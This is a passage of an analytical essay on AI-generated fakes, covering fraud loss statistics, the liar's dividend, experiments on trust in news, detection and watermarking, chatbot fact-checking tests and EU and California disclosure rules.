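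A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. This misses victims who never knew that a model wrote the messages, as the FBI acknowledges for investment fraud. It can also include people who mention AI for another reason. Swartz and colleagues describe a fake trading platform called Quantum AI, which fraudsters promoted with deepfakes of Elon Musk. A victim of a platform with a similar name would mention AI even if a person had done all the deceiving. Since investment fraud makes up about 70% of the AI-related losses, such complaints could inflate the total considerably. The $893 million could therefore be higher or lower than the losses AI contributed to.

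The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The testimony's account of fraud trends gives no figure for fraud involving AI. The FBI contributes reports to the FTC's database, so adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some losses twice. Both totals leave out most fraud because few victims report it to the authorities. The FTC estimates that the true cost to consumers in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

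Losses to impersonation grew more slowly than losses to investment fraud, which suggests that voice clones and deepfakes are not driving the increase. Losses to impostors rose by about 19%, from $2.95 billion in the FTC's 2024 data to $3.5 billion in 2025, according to its June release (FTC, 2026). Investment fraud losses rose by about 39%, from $5.7 billion to $7.9 billion. The categories overlap, though, since an investment fraudster may well impersonate someone.

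### Other reasons for the rise

Reported losses were rising steeply before ChatGPT was released. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, about $3 billion a year. From 2022 to 2025 they rose by about $3.5 billion a year. AI may have sustained an increase that would otherwise have slowed, but the trend has no obvious break to attribute to it.

Organised scam compounds are the best-supported alternative to AI as an explanation. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 25% more than the year before, and that increase accounts for about a third of the rise in the FBI's total. US prosecutors have restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency (Department of Justice, *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*). In April 2026, police in Dubai led a crackdown on at least nine centres,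 working with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security (IRS, *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*, 2026). Gangs of this size can run thousands of long conversations using only human workers, but they are also well placed to adopt AI, so the two explanations could both be right. FTC officials blamed both when they warned senators about robocalls (Broadband Breakfast, *FTC Warns of Rising Robocall Threat Driven by AI, Foreign Scammers*, 2026).

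Fast payments also help fraudsters keep more of what they take, which raises *G*. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. In the FTC's data, victims most often mention paying by credit card, but they lose the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency. Fast payments help explain why losses are so high, but they do less to explain the latest rise, since losses involving cryptocurrency grew by 22%, more slowly than total losses.

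Better reporting can't explain the rise in losses in 2024. The number of reports to the FTC stayed stable that year while losses rose by 25%, and the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money went from 27% to 38%. Better reporting is a more plausible explanation for the rise in 2025. HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024, so complaints rose by 17% in 2025 and the average loss by only about 7%. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 6%, reports would grow by a quarter even if the number of frauds stayed the same.

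The FTC attributes the long-term rise in losses largely to more people losing $100,000 or more. Under the break-even rule, we would instead expect cheap mass messages to produce many small losses, though these may go unreported. Large losses suggest weeks of patient conversation. Loss figures don't show whether a prisoner or a program conducted those conversations, but records from raided scam centres might. If software has taken over, each worker should be handling far more victims at once than in 2022, and the gangs should need fewer workers for the same takings.

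## What happens to trust when fakes are common

The harm from disbelieving genuine recordings is much harder to measure than the harm from fraud. A fraud leaves a payment that somebody can count, but a person who refuses to believe a genuine recording files no complaint and may never learn that she was wrong.

### When doubt is reasonable

Suppose 100 genuine videos of politicians are circulating, along with 2 fakes that look just as real. A video chosen at random from these has a 98% chance of being genuine. With 50 fakes, the chance falls to 67%. The probability that a video that looks genuine is genuine is *G*/(*G* + *F*), where *G* is the number of genuine videos and *F* is the number of convincing fakes, excluding AI clips that nobody believes. A viewer who trusts videos when 98% are genuine but hesitates when only 67% are is reacting sensibly, even if no fake has ever fooled her.

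Viewers are less likely to see a fake if they rely on a trusted source that filters out most of them. Suppose 100 genuine videos and 50 fakes are in circulation, and a newsroom that checks its material publishes 95 of the genuine videos and one fake. Then 95 of the 96 videos on its site are genuine, or about 99%, although a third of those in circulation are fake. This only helps viewers who know that a video really came from the newsroom, and forgers also copy newsrooms' names and layouts. Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026) describes an invented article attributed to Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, that was made to look like a page from the Guardian.

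People respond to the number of fakes they think exist, and they have several reasons to overestimate it. A fake that fools people makes the news, while a video that turns out to be genuine usually doesn't. People may also mistake AI's share of fact-checked content for its share of everything they see. In a 2024 survey by the regulator Ofcom, which Full Fact cites, 46% of respondents were unsure whether they had come across a deepfake in the previous week.

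A viewer who believes there are 50 fakes when there are 2 will think a genuine-looking video has a 67% chance of being genuine, when the actual chance is 98%. If an alarming article about deepfakes caused this mistake, the article would count as deceptive under Tarsney's definition, even if every sentence in it was accurate.

### Scepticism and general distrust

Useful scepticism makes people believe fakes less, while general distrust makes them believe true content less too. To tell the two apart, researchers have to show people both true and false items.

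Suppose people rate the credibility of true stories at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40. A good lesson lowers their rating of false stories to 25 and leaves true stories at 70, so the gap grows from 30 points to 45. A vague warning lowers both ratings by 15 points, to 55 and 25. The gap is still 30, and people are no better at telling true from false. An experiment that used only false stories would make the lesson and the warning look equally successful, because both lower the rating of false stories by 15 points.

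*Echoes of Doubt* (2025) separately measured the ability to tell genuine from false news ("truth discrimination") and the tendency to believe that news is false ("deception bias"). According to its subtitle, information about generative AI made news less believable.

Groups can differ in how readily they believe what they read without either being better at spotting fakes. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025), participants rated news articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). South Africans gave an average rating of 3.45, and people from other countries gave 3.04. The South Africans made smaller errors on the true articles and larger ones on the fakes, as we would expect from more trusting readers. People who read South African news more often showed the same pattern.

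Whether suspicion is useful depends on how common fakes are. In Shykula and colleagues' video test, viewers called 53% of AI clips and 24% of real ones fake. The table applies those rates to the two cases above.

| | 100 genuine videos, 2 fakes | 100 genuine videos, 50 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a video is genuine, if the viewer believes them all | 98% | 67% |
| Chance that a video she believes is genuine, if she rejects those that look fake to her | 99% | 76% |
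| Share of the videos she rejects that are genuine | 96% | 48% |

When fakes are rare, a suspicious viewer rejects 24 genuine videos to avoid one fake. When they are common, she rejects as many genuine videos but avoids 26 fakes, which may be worthwhile if being fooled would harm her seriously. People are probably more suspicious in a detection test than when scrolling through a feed, so the real numbers may be less extreme. Still, the same level of suspicion can be sensible on a platform with many fakes and lead mostly to mistakes on one with few.

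Distrust also does not reliably protect people from falsehoods, since someone who stops believing official sources may start believing less reliable ones. Full Fact cites a large Dutch study in which people with less trust in government and health institutions were more susceptible to misinformation.

### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. A politician caught on video can call the video a deepfake just as easily if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so voters learn little from the denial and have to fall back on how common they think fakes are. If they think a genuine-looking video is 98% likely to be real, the denial sounds desperate. If other people's fakes have lowered that figure to 67%, a supporter can accept the denial without being foolish, and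 the politician benefits without having made any fakes himself.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such claims work. They gave Americans a written report or a video of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Participants then saw either no response or one that the researchers had written for the politician. Some responses claimed that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around, and others accused the politician's opponents of smearing him.

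When the scandal was in writing, both kinds of false claim of misinformation won the politician more support than an apology or silence did. Williamson reports in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that the strategy worked on voters from different parties. The false claims were at least as effective as a plain denial. If a plain denial does nearly as well, politicians don't need AI to benefit from lying, and the extra gain from blaming misinformation may be small. A fact check could also eliminate the gain.

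Appealing to uncertainty did not help against video, and there were only some signs that accusing opponents did. This may be because people trust what they see more than what they read. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) points out another possible explanation. About half of the videos were already somewhat familiar to the participants, and people find familiar claims more believable.

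Grohmann and colleagues therefore used videos their participants were unlikely to know. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring their words during a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7, and the clip from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated).

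| | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Comey's leadership | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that Phelan's clip was manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that Comey's clip was manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Allowing for both politicians, claiming the video was a deepfake raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points compared with apologizing, which confirmed that the politician was drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.20 of this came from people believing the clip was manipulated. The other five sixths may come from the apology lowering ratings. So the result does not contradict that of Schiff and colleagues, whose video experiments compared false claims with silence rather than with an apology. An experiment that used unfamiliar videos and compared false claims, apologies and silence would show which explanation is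 right.

The most worrying figure in the table may be the 4.09 from people who had just read Phelan's apology for the speech. A score of 4 meant "undecided", so even after reading the apology they were unsure whether the clip was real. Perhaps the slurred speech reminded them of slowed-down recordings, a well-known kind of cheapfake.

In both sets of experiments, the false claims did not change general trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues found that people who thought the clip was manipulated trusted the media less, but the link was weak, and distrustful people may just be quicker to suspect a fake. All of these experiments predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, which have given voters better reasons to accept a denial.

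### Denials and doubts outside the laboratory

Politicians and defendants do try to dismiss real evidence as fake. The encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend* describes the case of Guy Reffitt, who was charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the riot of January 2021. His lawyer argued that some of the evidence might be AI-generated, but a jury convicted him in 2022. A court can hear witnesses and examine where a recording came from, so a vague suggestion of fakery is less useful there than on social media.

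In 2026, the same doubt fell on someone who was telling the truth. Another version of the *Liar's dividend* article notes that during the war with Iran, people wrongly identified genuine videos as AI, including one from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In March, The New York Times reported that he had posted a "proof of life" video. But anyone who thought the earlier video was fake could think the same of this one.

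Netanyahu's doubters were wrong, but they had grounds for suspicion. According to Full Fact, BBC Verify found AI-generated videos and fake satellite images of the war that together had drawn hundreds of millions of views. Full Fact had itself checked a fake image of a funeral for children killed in a missile strike in Iran. Such a fake can do damage even when the event it depicts is real, because anyone who wants to deny the event can prove that the image is fake.

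Mixing true and false material predates generative AI. In 2017, Emmanuel Macron's campaign for the French presidency said hackers had published genuine campaign files together with forged ones to cause confusion. Readers had no quick way to tell them apart, and a campaign in that position can easily dismiss the genuine files along with the forged ones. AI makes such forgeries easier to produce.

### What a picture quiz did to newspaper readers

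The best evidence on how awareness of fakes changes behaviour comes from a study of readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to show some readers how hard AI-generated pictures are to spot, then tracked what those readers did afterwards.

The newspaper invited subscribers by email and a small share of website visitors by pop-up between 25 February and 9 March 2025. 17,199 people took part, 94% of them subscribers. A random half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had generated the left picture, the right one, both or neither. The other half saw only real pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken.

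Readers got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz, barely more than the 25% they would have got by guessing among the four options. More than a third got every question wrong, and about one in 40 got all three right. In the other quiz, readers got 88% of the answers right.

Afterwards, readers who had taken the AI quiz were about 0.3 standard deviations more concerned about disinformation. They also trusted every outlet and platform slightly less. The table uses figures that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026, with trust on a scale from 0 to 3.

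| | Average trust after the country quiz | Change due to the AI quiz | Change as a share of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF, the public broadcasters | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| Bild, a tabloid | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

These are small changes. The 2025 paper reports that trust fell by 0.1 standard deviations and the 2026 presentation reports 0.05, apparently because the larger figure is for an index of all the outlets and the smaller one is for a typical single outlet. The distrust was general in the sense that readers also lost trust in sources they had good reason to believe. But they lost a much larger share of the little trust they had in social media, so the newspaper's relative position improved.

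The researchers could track about 6,000 of the participants on the newspaper's site. In the three days after the AI quiz, these readers visited about 2.5% more often than those who had taken the other quiz. The extra visits went mainly to political and economic news. After five days, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. By the fifth month, about 4.1% of the comparison group had cancelled, compared with 2.9% of those who took the four-minute AI quiz. That is nearly a third fewer cancellations, but the difference is only about 37 people, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues estimate that the extra retention is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

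Somewhat oddly, the gap in cancellations kept growing between the second month and the fifth, long after the extra visits had faded. Perhaps many subscribers could cancel only when their term ended, so a decision they made in March showed up in the summer. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different and smaller sample, found no remaining effect on concern or trust, but people can keep paying for a subscription after their worry fades.

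### Whether reliable outlets gain

Filipe Campante started from an economist's hunch that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable", as quoted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. In his team's model, readers choose sources by how far their reports tend to be from the truth. AI adds errors to every source, but a careful outlet can keep some of them out.

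Suppose a newspaper has an error of 1 and an anonymous feed has an error of 4. AI raises the feed's error by 3, to 7, but raises the newspaper's by only 1, to 2, because its staff check what they publish. Readers are right to trust the newspaper less than before, but they have more reason to choose it over the feed, because the gap between the two errors has grown from 3 to 5. If the newspaper were as easy to fool as the feed, its error would also rise by 3, so it would become less useful and the gap would stay at 3.

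The experiment fits this model, but it also fits other explanations. The newspaper ran the quiz, and it advertises with the slogan that truth cannot be generated, only investigated. Readers may have stayed because the quiz showed that their newspaper took fakes seriously. In September 2025, the same researchers worked with the newspaper on another trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), which gave readers information about AI's potential to generate misinformation. But a trial with the newspaper's own mailing list cannot show how people respond when they hear about deepfakes from other sources.

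The AI quiz also had no effect on how much people said they would pay for news, the other half of Campante's hunch. The extra visits came from people who already read the newspaper heavily. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, did not change their habits. So the experiment gives little reason to think that fear of fakes will send people who rarely read news to a reliable newspaper.

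An outlet that people don't already trust would find it harder to benefit when trust is scarce. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers rated their trust in it at 2.91 out of 3 before anyone mentioned AI. In Britain, a Full Fact poll from March 2026 found that government departments' websites were the only source more people trusted than distrusted to provide accurate information. A new outlet with honest reporters but no reputation may lose out, as newcomers on Freelancer.com did. Campante and colleagues' model also implies that trusted outlets can charge more as misinformation grows, which benefits their owners but may leave people who can't pay with worse information.

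Readers seem to want somebody to settle doubtful cases. In the poll, 35% of people said that if they were unsure about a political claim during an election, they would wait to see whether a trusted news organisation reported it, and only 5% would ask an AI tool. But 49% would search online, where people increasingly get their answer from an AI summary without visiting the newsroom that did the reporting. An outlet can therefore become more valuable to the public while losing the visits that pay for its work.

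### What polls about trust can show

A YouGov poll found that 80% of British adults were concerned about political misinformation, and only 3% thought it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one. Of those who were concerned, 57% said their concern had reduced their trust in the accuracy of mainstream media over the past year, 48% said the same of their trust in political institutions, and 27% said it had made them less likely to vote. Those groups make up about 46%, 38% and 22% of all adults.

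The poll can't show "how misinformation damages democracy", though Full Fact presents it as doing so. People are poor judges of why their own trust has changed, and a single poll can't show a trend. The questions also covered misinformation in general, so someone worried about misleading bar charts on a party's leaflets would count as concerned.

Worry is also a poor measure of harm because it can rise even when the number of fakes doesn't. In the German experiment, both groups of readers lived with the same number of fakes, but one group became more worried because they had learned, from four minutes of looking at pictures, that they couldn't spot the AI ones. That lesson might have been useful, but it wasn't evidence that any fake had harmed them. Similarly, a rise in worry from one year to the next may reflect more fakes or just more news about them.

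Trends in trust are more useful if we check when they began. Full Fact cites an OECD survey in which the share of people in Great Britain with little or no trust in the media rose from 48% to 65% between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 of those from October 2025, so most of the AI fakes it has dealt with appeared after that fall in trust and can't have caused it.

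Changes in where people get their news could also lower trust, even without AI. According to a Reuters Institute study that Full Fact cites, 39% of people aged 18 to 24 used social media as their main source of news by March 2026, up from 21% in 2015. In the YouGov poll, 88% of adults distrusted social media platforms to provide accurate information. People who move to a source they distrust may well say they trust the news less.

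None of this rules out an effect of AI since 2024. To find one, researchers would have to compare groups whose exposure to fakes differed for reasons unrelated to their politics, or look for a change in the trend in trust when a powerful generator came out. They would also have to ask about trust in specific outlets over time, because average trust across all news can fall when people stop believing anonymous accounts, which would be an improvement.

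Even a fall in trust in a particular outlet isn't always bad. Full Fact cites research which found that when news organisations retracted false stories, people's beliefs became more accurate but their trust in the organisations fell. An outlet that never admitted a mistake would have kept more trust but left its readers worse informed.

### How alarm about fakes can lower trust

Warnings about fakes can cause some of the distrust they describe. The readers in Munich's experiment lost a little trust in the public broadcasters although they had seen no false report by either one. Grohmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information less credible too. If newspapers, charities and politicians keep telling people that they can no longer believe what they see, some will stop believing even accurate reports.

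The evidence suggests that a single warning about deepfakes lowers trust only slightly and temporarily. The quiz lowered it by a few hundredths of a point, with no sign of an effect a year later. But people hear about deepfakes repeatedly, and no experiment has measured the effect of years of such coverage. All of this coverage, including well-meant warnings, also helps politicians who want to deny genuine recordings.

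Warnings probably do less harm if they help people tell fakes from genuine material, as Guo and colleagues' lessons about one generator's faults did. A warning can also identify a specific false video that is circulating, or name a source to trust for voting times. Anyone planning a public campaign could first test it with both true and false stories, and drop it if people simply believed less of everything.

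Teenagers may already be responding to uncertainty in that way. In a November 2025 poll by Full Fact and Internet Matters, 60% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they ignored what politicians and parties say because they didn't know whether they could trust them. The poll doesn't show whether AI contributed, and teenagers have ignored politicians for a long time. But teenagers who ignore every party's statements also miss the accurate ones, and the government plans to let 16-year-olds vote.

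## The cost of checking what is real

A teenager who ignores everything politicians say at least saves herself the work of checking it. Checking costs time or money whether or not the item turns out to be fake. It is worth doing when

*f* × *L* > *k*

where *f* is the chance that the item is fake, *L* the loss from believing a fake and *k* the cost of a check that would expose it. If one distressed call in 1,000 is a fraud and each fraud takes $5,400, as in Martinez, skipping the check costs $5.40 on average, so a two-minute call to the daughter is a bargain. A false post about a politician costs any one reader almost nothing, so she will rarely find it worth even a minute, although the loss to everybody together may be large.

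Making deception easier raises *f*, which makes more checks worthwhile. But people also have to check the genuine items, which in the telephone example are 999 of every 1,000. Ferrara calls this extra work an "epistemic tax". The size of this burden depends on whether AI also makes checking easier, and on who bears it.

### Detection software

A detector is a program trained on examples to tell AI-made items from genuine ones. It gives each new item a score, and the operator decides how high a score counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. Macko and colleagues combined two detectors, which still missed half of the machine-written social-media posts in one test.

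Ferrara notes that compressing or editing a file can defeat a detector. Detectors will also almost always lag behind generators, according to AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026). Academic publishers are starting to use detectors anyway, partly in response to cases like one in April 2026, when the New England Journal of Medicine withdrew a paper because somebody had used AI to alter a clinical image.

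Even a much better detector makes many mistakes when fakes are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of AI-made pictures and wrongly flags only 2% of genuine ones. An insurer runs it on 10,000 photographs of damaged cars, 100 of them AI-made. A fact checker runs it on 10,000 pictures that already looked suspicious, 2,400 of them AI-made (24%, the share of suspected AI cases among Full Fact's checks).

| | AI-made pictures flagged | Genuine pictures flagged | Share of flags that are mistakes |
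|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, 100 AI-made | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| Fact checker, 2,400 AI-made | 2,280 | 152 | 6% |

The detector is still useful to the insurer if a person looks at what it flags. Checking the flagged pictures takes about 24 hours at five minutes each, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. If the insurer instead rejects every flagged claim, it saves those 24 hours, but 198 honest customers then have to prove that their cars are dented.

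### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator adds to its output. In a picture it might be a slight change to the pixels, and in text a preference for certain words over others that would fit equally well. People don't notice it, but a program given the pattern can detect it. Google's version, SynthID, has spread beyond Google. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. Watermarking text is more controversial. When Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's writing, some people claimed that watermarks make AI writing worse, but experts rejected the claim (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

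Finding a watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered an item, but not finding one proves little, because a forger can sometimes remove the watermark or use an open model that never adds one. In the earlier example of 100 genuine videos and 50 convincing fakes, a video that looks genuine has a 67% chance of being genuine. Thirteen of Full Fact's 112 suspected AI items had a SynthID watermark. If the same share of the 50 fakes had one, the absence of a watermark would raise that chance only to 69%.

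Genuine media can instead carry a signed record of its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was edited. C2PA is an open standard for these records. The camera or editing program computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and if somebody has changed the file without recording the change, the code no longer matches. Ibrahim (2026) writes in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that a record signed by the camera at the moment of capture verifies the picture's origin and whether anyone has altered it. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells this technology, but concedes that it is no "silver bullet" and will take time to become ubiquitous.

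A record can be lost when somebody takes a screenshot or a website strips the data attached to a file. It also doesn't show whether the caption is true, and real pictures with false captions were the most common kind of misleading image in Chrysidis and colleagues' data. A signed date would at least expose an old photograph that somebody presents as new.

How much viewers can learn from a missing record depends on how many people use the system. Suppose there are 100 genuine videos and 50 fakes, and none of the fakes have records. If 10 of the genuine videos have records, a video without one has a 64% chance of being genuine. That is barely lower than the 67% chance for all 150 videos, so viewers learn almost nothing. If 90 have records, the chance falls to 17%. Viewers are then right to be suspicious of videos without records, and a witness who filmed something real on an old phone will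 struggle to be believed.

### Calling back

Confirming a request through a second channel works no matter how good the fake is. For example, someone who receives an urgent request by phone can hang up and call the supposed caller on a number she already has.

Calling to confirm a payment request costs the same whatever the amount at stake. If an employee earns $30 an hour and the call takes five minutes, it costs $2.50. For a transfer of $1.7 million, roughly the average in the Hong Kong fraud, the call is worth making if more than about one request in 680,000 is fraudulent. For a $50 payment, it is worth making only if more than one in 20 is. It therefore makes sense for companies to require a call before every large transfer, but fraudsters who steal small sums from many people will mostly escape this check.

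Calling back fails if the fraudster supplies the number, or keeps the victim on the line as the callers in Martinez did. It also doesn't help with a video of strangers in a distant war, because the viewer has nobody to call. To verify the video, a reporter has to find a witness or a second recording, which can take hours.

### Chatbots as fact checkers

AI would reduce the work of checking much further if it could do that reporter's job. Fact checkers already use it to sort material. Science Feedback, for example, used a language model to discard irrelevant posts before people judged the rest. In July 2025, X began a trial in which AI programs could draft Community Notes, though human raters still decided which ones appeared. Drafting with AI reduces the work of writing notes but not of rating them, so the volunteer raters can end up with the same kind of backlog as the reviewer in Musser's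 model.

Many people ask a chatbot instead of consulting fact checkers. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that social-media users who did this during India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025 often got more falsehoods. Platforms were cutting back on human fact checkers at the time.

In August 2026, Full Fact published a test of how chatbots handle fresh claims. From February, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing each article and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Several models said an AI-made picture of a broken Ryanair window was real. Grok and a Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of an Iranian children's funeral. Chatbots also made the opposite mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, said real footage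 of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions its reporters asked, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. If they tested every article the charity published, at its usual pace of about one a day, then at least one model gave a wrong answer for roughly a fifth of the claims. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said Google's own website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran its test only after Full Fact had contacted it, when the models could presumably find Full Fact's articles. OpenAI objected, more convincingly, that the questions contained links to social-media posts rather than the pictures themselves.

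Chatbots did better in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Search engines failed to challenge a story more often than the chatbots did. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, but Microsoft Bing's usually didn't.

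The two tests probably had different results because of when the questions were asked. NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story in NPR's test, and the chatbots could search the web for reliable reports. Full Fact asked its questions before it had published its own article. Once the article was online, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window corrected its answer. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation from New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said that he was not the mayor. Morgan Wack, one of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones, which is typical of the first hours after an event.

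Chatbots have mainly made it easier to pass on a check that somebody else has made, and they do this well. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found that source and summarised it for him. But AI has made it easier to create new fakes as well as to copy old ones, and somebody still has to do the first check of each new fake.

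### Who pays for checking

People check too little when someone else would bear the loss. A bank can easily delay a suspicious transfer, but if the customer bears the loss from fraud, the bank gains little from delays that annoy its other customers. If the bank has to refund the victim, delaying the transfer can save it money.

Social media has this problem on a larger scale. Cuihua Shen, a communication researcher quoted in UC Davis' *How to spot AI-generated images*, compares good information to clean water in a reservoir, which a few polluters can ruin for everyone. Shen argues that telling people to be sceptical shifts the burden of misinformation from the platforms to their users, who can no longer save effort by believing what they see.

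The fake picture of a protest in Turkey, which had more than 11 million views on X, shows how wasteful this can be. Ten seconds of checking for each view would have added up to about 30,000 hours, or fifteen years of full-time work. One check by the platform, shown to everyone who saw the picture, would have taken a tiny fraction of that time.

Shen's argument about costs is convincing, but the research behind the article measures media literacy. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test developed with 1,498 people in the United States and Singapore. It has 18 questions on which people rate themselves and 16 with right and wrong answers, because confidence is a poor guide to competence. Teachers could use the test to find out whether a course works, but it doesn't show who bears the costs when people lack these skills.

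In another study, Shen's team analysed more than 28,000 AI-generated images from Instagram and found that even the most realistic ones tended to contain implausible bodies, impossible behaviour or fantastical settings. Those clues help people recognise that a picture of Jesus made of shrimps is fake, but a forged expense receipt doesn't contain them.

Platforms are well placed to check what is real, but they may earn money from the attention that fakes attract. Čejková found in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* that in July 2024 Meta changed its policy on manipulated media from removing it to labeling it. A label leaves the user to decide what to believe. Meta still removes some dangerous claims, such as promotions of miracle cures, which is probably why it took down a fake news report that claimed a well-known Czech cardiologist had just been murdered and showed the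 cardiologist recommending such a cure. The fact-checking group Demagog had done the work of exposing the video, and the account that posted it is active again.

Courts can examine evidence more thoroughly than people scrolling through a feed, but somebody has to pay for the experts. If lawyers can routinely demand proof that a recording is genuine, the side with less money may have to give up good evidence because it can't afford to authenticate it. Newsrooms have to check material quickly, and checking takes staff time. A fact checker who publishes one article a day and devotes a quarter of them to suspected AI fakes has less time for misleading statements by politicians.

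### What disclosure law requires in December 2026

Disclosure laws move some of the cost to the companies that make and use AI. The most extensive one is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. It distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity (Addleshaw Goddard). Its main duties, as described in Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, are:

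- Providers must make chatbots, voice assistants and agents tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that a machine can detect it.
- Deployers must visibly or audibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

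Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking the systems' output. That grace period has expired, and a provider that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The EU was still working on common standards for marking when the deadline arrived, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

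For now, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic (European Commission). It generally requires two kinds of marking, such as a signed record and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Providers also have to offer a detector for their own marks, in principle for free, and make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which would spare fact checkers from trying each company's tool. Detecting AI content whose marks have been removed is optional under the code, because the available tools don't yet meet the Act's standards.

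Federal action in the United States has been limited (Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026)), although a 2025 law bans publishing sexually explicit images, including AI forgeries, without the subject's consent. California has gone further with its AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026 and requires providers with many users to put machine-detectable disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026)). The Act is part of a plan to label AI content as fake and much genuine content as real, and to display both labels prominently online, according to an analysis from the California State Assembly.

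### Whether labelling rules reach deceivers

A fraudster who is willing to steal $5,400 won't label his deepfake. A foreign propagandist won't either, and European regulators can hardly fine him. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) points out that people can make deepfakes anonymously, so regulators may not know whom to fine.

The duty to label is more likely to affect people with a business or reputation to protect, such as the influencers and political consultants who already make their use of AI obvious. The channel behind "Dr. Isabela Navarro", the invented doctor who praises honey, could lose its advertising income. Regulators don't have to prove that such a channel meant to deceive anyone, because the EU's definition of a deepfake doesn't depend on intent. The exception for personal use is narrow. Under the draft guidelines of May 2026, it wouldn't protect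 someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies, though a platform that only distributed the clip wouldn't count as a deployer (Conventus Law).

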